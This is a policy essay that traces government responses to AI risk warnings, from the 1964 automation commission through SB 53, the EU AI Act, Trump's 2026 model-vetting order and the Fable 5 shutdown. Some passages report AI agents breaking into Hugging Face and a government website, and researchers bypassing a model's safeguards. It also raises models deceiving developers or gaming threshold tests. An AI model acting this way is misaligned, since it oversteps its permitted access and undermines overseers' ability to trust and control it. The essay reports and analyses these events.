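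SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An OpenAI employee who had reported the June alert to the authorities would have struggled to show a danger on that scale, although the alert came before a serious break-in. The employee might have had a stronger claim if OpenAI was breaching another duty under the act. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

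In Europe, an employee's protection depends on what the AI Act forbids. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who reports a company for ignoring one may well be reporting a breach. Someone who thinks the whole AI race is reckless, as Coxon does, is not reporting a breach by saying so.

The federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 comes closest to closing the gap because it covers dangers that are not yet illegal. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), and companies could not force such disputes into private arbitration. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*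 (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

Even the federal bill might not have helped the three OpenAI researchers, because METR is a private non-profit and sharing material with it would not clearly count as a protected report. Korbak would have a much stronger claim if he is right that OpenAI dismissed him for the concerns he raised internally, and a court could check the company's records for the reason. The House package described in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, could replace state laws on frontier safety. Staff in California could then lose protection unless Congress included protections at least as strong.

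### What the cases can and can't prove

These cases are a biased sample, since nobody outside a company knows how many employees raised a concern and got a good answer, or how many decided to say nothing. A count of resignations means little without the normal turnover rate to compare it with. Kokotajlo's figure of nearly half is striking, but some people leave every fast-growing company for better offers, and he could not speak for everyone who left.

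Most of the disputes involve OpenAI, but that doesn't prove it treats critics worst. Several of its critics moved to Anthropic, which attracts people worried about safety, and OpenAI has let many employees speak publicly. One of its alignment engineers, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, said in a video released in September that the companies were racing "kind of blindfolded". The lack of similar cases at xAI or DeepSeek could mean that staff are satisfied, that they are afraid, or that the companies hired few people to look for risks.

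Coxon and Kokotajlo both risked a great deal of money by warning in public, which is good evidence that they were sincere, though not that they were right. Almost a quarter of the people who signed the July 2026 staff letter on its first day withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid attention online, and others may have doubted that their employers' endorsement of the letter would protect them.

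The companies appear to tolerate general statements about danger more than the sharing of particular facts by staff. Hubinger could say that AI might kill everyone, while OpenAI's disputes with Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni were over information. Companies do have to protect trade secrets and customers' data. But the public already knows that many researchers are afraid, and now needs details of incidents and tests, which are the hardest things for an employee to disclose safely. The economists who left OpenAI partly over unpublished findings on jobs had the same difficulty.

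According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. If so, OpenAI failed to act on warnings, which a company can do without silencing anyone.

To show suppression, investigators would need to compare people who raised concerns with similar colleagues who didn't, and see whether the first group lost jobs, promotions or pay more often. In a single case, they could check whether the company began its investigation before or after the employee complained, and whether it kept others who had broken the same rule. Developers could also publish their standard exit agreements, the number of safety concerns staff raise each year, and how many of those led to a change. SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel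 and brief their directors on it, so these companies should have much of this information. An outside body could also survey staff confidentially about whether they had ever kept a concern to themselves, and why.

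## How governments answered the warnings before 2026

Governments have received warnings about computers since at least the 1960s. They have usually responded, but seldom with rules that companies had to follow. The strongest US federal response to the 2023 warnings about AI lasted less than 15 months.

### Automation and the commission of 1964

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", its term for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Michael Harrington, who had written a well-known book on American poverty. They argued that automated factories could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour, but that people who lost their jobs to machines would be unable to buy those goods, since most Americans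 got their income from work. They estimated that over 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official count.

*The Triple Revolution* called for an adequate income for every family as a matter of right, along with public works, cheap housing and the training of 100,000 extra teachers a year. It proposed that the government encourage automation, but use licences to control its speed and direction so that fewer people suffered. It also called for planning bodies under democratic control to gather data on how automation affected society at different speeds. Many critics of AI developers now want something similar.

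A White House lawyer replied to the memorandum on 6 April, promising "thoughtful consideration". Johnson (1964) had already proposed a commission on automation on 9 March, in *Letter to the President of the Senate*, so the memorandum did not prompt the commission. Congress created it that August. Its 14 members included union leaders, company executives, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and the economist Robert Solow. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers, because his company sold them.

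The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress heard witnesses throughout 1965 and published its conclusions in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). It rejected the memorandum's central claim. Output per hour of work had grown 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, up from 2 per cent a year in the decades before, and the commission thought growing demand could absorb an increase of that size. In its view, technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs, while the growth of the whole economy determined how many people were out of work and for how long.

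Yet they accepted much of the proposed remedy, recommending that the government offer useful work to people who could not find any, guarantee a minimum family income and provide 14 years of free schooling. The chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in his own introduction that nobody should consider deliberately slowing technology.

By then the alarm had faded. Unemployment had been about 5 per cent when Congress created the commission and was 3.8 per cent when it reported, according to the Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014). The historian Jerry Prout, whose book *Chasing Automation* the Bureau of Labor Statistics has reviewed, finds that the country's attention had moved to Vietnam and inflation. In an article excerpted by Bunk, he writes that the commission's proposals were "ultimately shelved". The idea of a guaranteed minimum income returned in President Richard Nixon's plan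 to reform welfare. The plan passed the House of Representatives by 243 votes to 155 in April 1970 but failed in the Senate, according to Remapping Debate (2013).

The response therefore reached the level of study. The commission did well on the first two tests of open weighing because it published its evidence and brought together people with opposing interests, but it could only make recommendations. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on new technologies, but closed it in 1995.

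The memorandum's signers were wrong about the near future, which is a good reason to be cautious about forecasts of mass unemployment now. The commission's report is still a useful precedent because its members doubted the forecast but recommended protection in case people did lose their jobs.

### The White House report of 2016

The next federal inquiry was also fairly open. In 2016 the Obama administration held five public workshops, one of them on the safety and control of AI, and more than 2,000 people attended in person. It also invited written comments and published the 161 it received. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) describes how people who worried about superintelligence took part. MIRI is a Californian research institute that studies how to keep superintelligent AI under control.

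In October 2016, the U.S. government published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report acknowledged the fear that machines might improve themselves until nobody could understand or control them, but concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It estimated that AI matching people across the full range of mental tasks was at least decades away. It also argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near future whether or not the fears were justified. The government should address the security, privacy and safety problems AI already had, and fund research on the harder ones.

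The second reason was a good one for the policies that officials were considering at the time, because better security and more safety research make sense to optimists and pessimists alike. It does not hold for a policy that is worthwhile only if the fears are justified, such as a halt to training. The first reason was also less certain than its wording suggested, since a footnote gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away.

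The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) objected to the report's tone in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. He suspected that officials knew AI would have a greater impact than mobile computing but compared the two to avoid alarming the public.

The government again responded with study, but officials also published the comments and explained why they would not act on the warning. The administration left office three months later. Donald Trump's main AI order of his first term, issued in February 2019, focused on keeping America in the lead.

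### 2023: promises, hearings and an order

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 pressed governments to consider the kind of policy the 2016 report had left aside. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not pause, and to track the most capable systems and the largest concentrations of computing power. They also asked for public money for safety research and for institutions that could cope with the economic and political disruption they expected.

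No government imposed a moratorium. On the day newspapers reported the letter, the British government published a paper on AI promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). When the proposed six months ended, the Future of Life Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), in which signers now called for laws. A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He also welcomed "a flurry of regulatory activity".

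Much of that activity began in the US Senate. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most powerful models. In July, after the Center for AI Safety had published its one-sentence statement on extinction, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei testified to the same subcommittee. Two of its members, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system that September, but Congress never passed one. The Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a separate series of closed-door AI forums with senators, company heads, union leaders and academics. These led in May 2024 to the Senate leaders' main response, a plan to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence.

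The White House moved faster by asking companies for promises. On 21 July 2023 it announced the eight voluntary commitments, and Biden (2023) said in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* that they were "real, and they're concrete". When eight more companies signed in September, the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

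On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act of 1950. A company had to report if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, roughly five times the estimated figure for GPT-4. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The company had to describe its training plans, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

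This was a binding rule, and it met one of the letter's requests almost exactly by letting the government track capable models and concentrations of computing power. However, the companies reported to officials, not the public, and the order gave nobody the power to stop a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not adopted the rule when Biden left office. Before an international meeting of AI safety institutes that November, the department published *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*, a list of what it had done under the order.

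Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Governments also agreed to support a scientific review of AI's risks, led by Bengio, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models. None of this bound companies, so the summit reached only the grades of acknowledgement and study. Still, it came as close as any official response to treating extinction as the "global priority" the signers of the one-sentence statement had asked for.

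China already had binding rules, which since August 2023 had required companies offering generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The rules deal mainly with what content the systems may produce, so they address a different concern from the one in the letters.

### 2024: thresholds in Seoul and a law in Europe

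At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East went further than the White House signatories had. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the following summit and to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Several signatories missed the deadline, and the largest developers have since weakened their pledges to stop. Yet the Seoul promise produced documents that outsiders can read and compare, which was not possible in 2022.

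The European Union went furthest with its AI Act, which took effect in August 2024 and whose duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act is only partly an answer to the warnings of 2023, because the European Commission proposed it in 2021, two years before the pause letter. That draft contained no duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, despite late resistance from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead.

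Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation for regulators, give other firms the information they need to build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

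A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Independent experts, including Bengio, wrote it with comments from about a thousand participants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still show regulators by other means that they comply.

Most of what the Act requires developers to produce goes to the Commission's AI Office, so the public learns less than the regulator does. The signers of the pause letter had also asked for liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission had proposed a directive that would have made it easier to sue over such harm, but in February 2025 it said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring.

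### SB 1047, the Californian bill that failed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Russell all supported it. The bill, by the state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. It would have given their developers five main duties:

1. Before training, write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure they could shut it down completely.
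2. Before release, assess whether the model could cause or help to cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.
3. Hold the model back if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.
4. Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and publish edited versions of the safety plan and the audit.
5. Report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

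The attorney general could have sued companies that broke these rules. The third duty would have made SB 1047 the first American law to forbid the release of a dangerous model, although the company would have been the first to judge the risk.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but thought the bill would give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a company used a model somewhere risky, such as in running the electricity grid, or for something harmless.

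The first objection is fair, because the number of calculations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. But that is a reason to cover more models, and exactly a year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. He may have found a rough threshold easier to accept when companies that crossed it had to publish documents rather than hold back a product.

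### 2025: repeal in Washington, disclosure in the states

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office, which ended the binding duty to report to the Commerce Department. The AGORA tracker now lists the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, as defunct. Three days later Trump signed his own order (Federal Register, 2025), which told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and remove whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

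Nobody formally cancelled the voluntary commitments, but officials were no longer asking companies to keep them. FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments under the new administration. Inflection AI and Scale AI said they would, Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

International attention also shifted away from catastrophic risk. In January 2025 Bengio and 95 other experts published the review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Two weeks later, at the Paris summit, JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. About 60 countries signed a statement there on inclusive and sustainable AI that included little about catastrophe, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Both governments then removed "safety" from the names of their testing institutes. The institutes kept testing models,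 so this part of the 2023 response survived in a narrower form.

With federal rules gone, the debate moved to the states, and Republicans in Congress tried to stop them from regulating AI. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

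On 11 December 2025, Trump acted without Congress and issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated aim was to promote American security and "dominance across many domains". The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the laws stood unless a court or Congress overturned them.

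By the end of 2025, California and New York had both passed laws on frontier AI models. After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had asked a group of academics to study how to regulate these models. In June 2025 they recommended disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Newsom signed SB 53, which follows much of that advice, on 29 September. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June with a ban, like the one in SB 1047, on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

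The table compares the two laws, as agreed by the end of 2025, with the vetoed bill and the European rules for the riskiest models.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must publish | Edited safety plan and audit | Summary of training content | Safety framework; a report with each new model, including its risk assessments | Safety framework and similar reports |
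| What it must report to officials | Incidents, within 72 hours | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; risks of models used only by its own staff | Incidents, within 72 hours |
| Can officials keep a dangerous model off the market? | Yes, through the courts | Yes, from August 2026 | No | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, $3 million for repeat offences |
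| In force | Never | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The main duties in both state laws fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fines are small for companies of that size. SB 53 does make voluntary commitments binding in one respect, because a developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the developer writes that framework itself and can legally change it, even to drop a pledge, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

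SB 53 should also help address the lack of an accident count. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents developers report, without naming the companies.

### Requests and results

The table shows the highest grade of response each main request received and what was left of that response at the end of 2025.

| Request | Official response | Highest grade | Position at the end of 2025 |
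|---|---|---|---|
| 1964: income as a right, licences to control the speed of automation | US commission, which backed an income floor but not the licences | Study | Shelved |
| 2016: prepare for superintelligence | Public workshops and a report explaining why the fear should not drive policy | Study | Later administrations set other priorities |
| March 2023: a moratorium on training | None | None | No moratorium |
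| March 2023: track models and computing power | Biden's reporting rule | Binding rule | Revoked; the EU and California get some of the same information |
| March 2023: outside audits | Voluntary tests with government institutes; EU duty to evaluate the riskiest models | Binding rule | EU duty in force, but developers may do much of the testing themselves |
| March 2023: liability for harm | Proposed EU directive | None | Withdrawn |
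| May 2023: make the risk of extinction a global priority | Bletchley Declaration, testing institutes, scientific review | Study | Review continues; the institutes have narrower aims |
| 2024: forbid the release of dangerous models | SB 1047 | None, after the veto | Two state laws requiring disclosure instead |

Officials generally responded to these warnings. They held hearings, ordered studies and gave reasons for their decisions, and in Europe they passed a law. They came closest to ignoring the request for a moratorium. Governments heard evidence about licences and testing, but no major government appears to have held a public inquiry into a moratorium and published its reasons for refusing one.

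Between 2023 and 2025, Washington largely responded with study and promises, which it later withdrew. Europe and California responded differently. In California, a rejected bill led to a study and then to a weaker law. The warning lost much of its force, but the law still changed what companies have to do.

Whether withdrawing a response means ignoring the warning depends on why the government withdrew it. The commission's proposals of 1966 faded after unemployment had fallen, which removed much of the reason for them. The danger that Biden's order addressed had not receded in this way, since models were more capable in January 2025 than when he signed it. Trump also revoked the order before telling officials to review its results, which suggests that he did not base the decision on what the reports had shown.

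The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI on the ground that it hindered innovation. Voters could read that promise before the election, so there is a reasonable case that the repeal was a refusal with a public reason, even if few people based their vote on it.

The Commerce Department's files could help show whether Trump ended a useful rule. The rule was working if developers' reports from 2024 described dangerous test results or prompted a company to change a model, but ending it did little harm if they contained little that officials didn't already know. Neither administration has published the reports, even in summary, so the public cannot tell which is true.

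## How governments answered the warnings in 2026

The Trump administration spent 2025 removing federal rules on AI and trying to stop states from making their own. By the summer of 2026, its officials were deciding, mostly in private, when the public could use each of the most capable American models. Other governments and the United Nations discussed the dangers much more openly in 2026, but of these only the European Union gained strong new powers over developers.

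### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company shared it only with selected partners. White House officials then prepared an order that would let the government examine such models before release. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but called off the ceremony. Lennett reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had campaigned against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). On 2 June he signed a nearly identical version.

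The scheme has four parts:

1. Security agencies devise secret tests of how well a model can hack, and choose the level at which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, decides which models have reached that level.
3. Developers that take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it.
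4. Selected "trusted partners" also get early access, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The tests measure hacking ability, so the scheme addresses only one of the dangers in the warnings. A model that could replace a million office workers or deceive its developers would not count as a covered model unless it was also good at hacking.

Trump's order calls participation voluntary and rules out any mandatory licence, although some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that Trump chose the right structure but should have made it compulsory. He probably couldn't have done so alone. According to a legal analysis in Just Security, a compulsory scheme would have needed either an existing statute, which Trump did not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

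### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days later the Commerce Department found that it could use export control law. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of its newest Mythos model with extra safeguards. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards and got the model to do security work that Anthropic had meant to block. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter that applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could not use either model without a licence.

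Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department let some trusted partners back in, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious use. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that none of this appeared in the Federal Register, where the government normally publishes its rules.

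Outsiders can't easily judge whether Fable 5 was dangerous enough to justify the order. Anthropic said that other available models could do the same things and that defenders did them routinely, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If Anthropic was right, switching off one model achieved little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that claim, and the government has not published its evidence.

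Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials had another motive, and were less afraid of the model than keen to hurt Anthropic. The administration had been feuding with the company over its limits on military use, and in March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

OpenAI's case counts against that theory. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news". The administration cleared the model for general release on 8 July. OpenAI had a contract for classified work with the Defense Department, so officials had no comparable reason to punish it. They did treat the two companies differently, making a request to OpenAI before its launch but giving Anthropic an order after its own. They may have been harsher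 on Anthropic and still sincerely worried about both models.

The National Law Review also describes a limit on what such measures can do. On 16 July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to let anyone download the weights. The model beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. Moonshot must have trained it long before the June order, so the shutdown didn't cause its success. But its release supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that restrictions on the best models gain only months. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) goes further and warns that the restrictions could hand Chinese companies a victory.

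### A licence in all but name

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these measures amount to licensing because the administration now determines the standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it. Commentators on the right have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the voluntary programme as involuntary preapproval in practice.

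"Licensing" fairly describes the effect, but Congress hasn't passed a licensing law, so a company that released a model without asking wouldn't break one. But it would risk receiving a letter like Lutnick's. This gives officials a great deal of power over a company that fears them, with no settled procedure for using it.

Officials finished the detailed framework for the scheme by early August and told a handful of firms at a meeting that they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Hours after the meeting, OpenAI disclosed two more security breaches. The non-profit Protect Democracy then sued for information about the framework, Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government reached an agreement with the group in September but later declined to hand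 over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Four months after officials finished the framework, basic facts about it are still not public. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's submission of its Astra model is public knowledge only because Altman chose to mention it.

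### Should the tests be secret?

The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private, and it ignored repeated requests for comment from CBS News. There is still a reasonable security case for some secrecy. Published hacking tests would tell attackers which abilities to look for in a model, and a developer could train its models to score just below the threshold. A public account of how Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards would have helped others do the same. The government also can't spend months consulting the public before acting on a dangerous model that is already on sale.

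Critics mostly accept this. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) concedes that governments have good reason to review models with advanced hacking skills, but objects that they have long known how to do so without hiding the whole process. For decades, export rules have set public thresholds, such as encryption key length or chip performance, so that companies could work out whether the rules applied to them. Officials kept only their assessment methods classified. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* similarly argues that the government could publish its definition of a covered model and its criteria without helping attackers.

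Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner gives the hypothetical example of the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats. He doesn't claim that this has happened, but nobody outside could tell if it had. Secrecy may even weaken the scheme itself, since Semafor found that people in the industry feared that firms outside the August briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

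Security justifies secrecy about the test questions, the flaws that testers find and perhaps the first hours of an emergency, but not about the definition of a covered model, the rules for choosing partners or the number of models the government has reviewed. The government can also explain an emergency order publicly later. More than five months after Fable 5 came back, Lutnick's department could describe in general terms what it feared without giving anyone a method of attack.

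### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On 14 September, less than a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. His own officials had by then been vetting frontier models for three months. He sounded more open to the subject as the autumn went on. On 29 September he issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), though its title suggests enthusiasm more than alarm. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

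In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

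The president's tone changed more than his policy did. Throughout this period his officials could intervene against a particular model while he refused general rules for developers, and the November remarks fit that approach. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of the task force does too, because it treats AI as a matter of national security. The White House has not responded comparably to people who worry about jobs or about a few companies holding too much power.

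### The Security Council meeting

The other main response of the autumn was a public briefing of the UN Security Council on 23 September. France, which held the council's presidency that month, brought in the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face and the scientist Yoshua Bengio. A European diplomat told Reuters the aim was to show the practical risks of losing control of AI, including whether algorithms reacting to one another might someday start a war, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. Days earlier, a UN scientific panel had concluded that the break-in at Hugging Face gave no assurance that people can reliably keep such systems under control. On the day of the briefing, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and opened non-public files.

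Bengio asked for the most, including licences, compulsory insurance and proof of safety. Amodei asked for common tests, incident reports and a ban on AI-made biological weapons, and Altman for standards covering abilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, Altman also warned of losing control of the future and of letting one person, company or country impose its views on everyone else. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, but the risks were too big for any one company to manage.

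Four of the Council's permanent members replied as follows:

| Country | Speaker | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | No global regulatory scheme; governments should build their own expertise and share good practice |
| China | Fu Cong, UN ambassador | Better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, with equal weight for development and security |
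| Britain | Ed Miliband, Foreign Secretary | Rigorous testing, government access to what developers know, stronger defences, and one set of global standards |
| France | Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | An international framework, as the world needed at the start of the atomic age |

Miliband answered the companies most directly. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he told the Security Council that the founders of the technology were saying they could not prevent disaster alone, and that "we cannot ignore them" because they were right. But any permanent member, including the United States, can veto a binding resolution, and Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

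Kratsios's argument that nobody can govern a technology they don't understand is awkward for his government, which had ordered one model off the market in June and held back another. He could correctly answer that intervening against one model takes less understanding than writing rules for the whole world. But Amodei had asked for shared tests and incident reports, which would help governments understand the technology better.

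The day after the meeting, Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House. Both spoke about AI in general terms. Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep it under human control, and Trump promised important discussions, Hürriyet Daily News reports. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had proposed an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, almost a year before Guterres's deadline.

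### Europe's new powers and the Paris Call

The June shutdown had also alarmed America's allies. At a summit of the G7 group of rich democracies, French President Emmanuel Macron had lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He said there that it would harm everyone if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. European governments that wanted protection from dangerous models now also wanted to be shielded from sudden American decisions about those models.

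The European Union has the strongest government powers over AI. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models by inspecting the models, restricting their sale in Europe and fining developers. It has started slowly. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps within weeks, after each had disclosed break-ins by its AI agents.

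The investigations could fail on legal grounds. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers tests a company runs on its own models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Commission might answer that a test is no longer just research once it reaches someone else's server. If the lawyers are right, a developer has to control the risks of a model it sells in Europe but has much more freedom with an experimental model that may be more dangerous.

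The American scheme has a similar gap. The government gets access to a covered model shortly before release, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers set no deadlines or common limits on risk. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define an intolerable level of risk and not to exceed it, so the Paris Call is a step back on that point. The promise to share alerts is more useful, because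 the Hugging Face case showed how long one company can know something that others need to hear.

### The Manchester Compact

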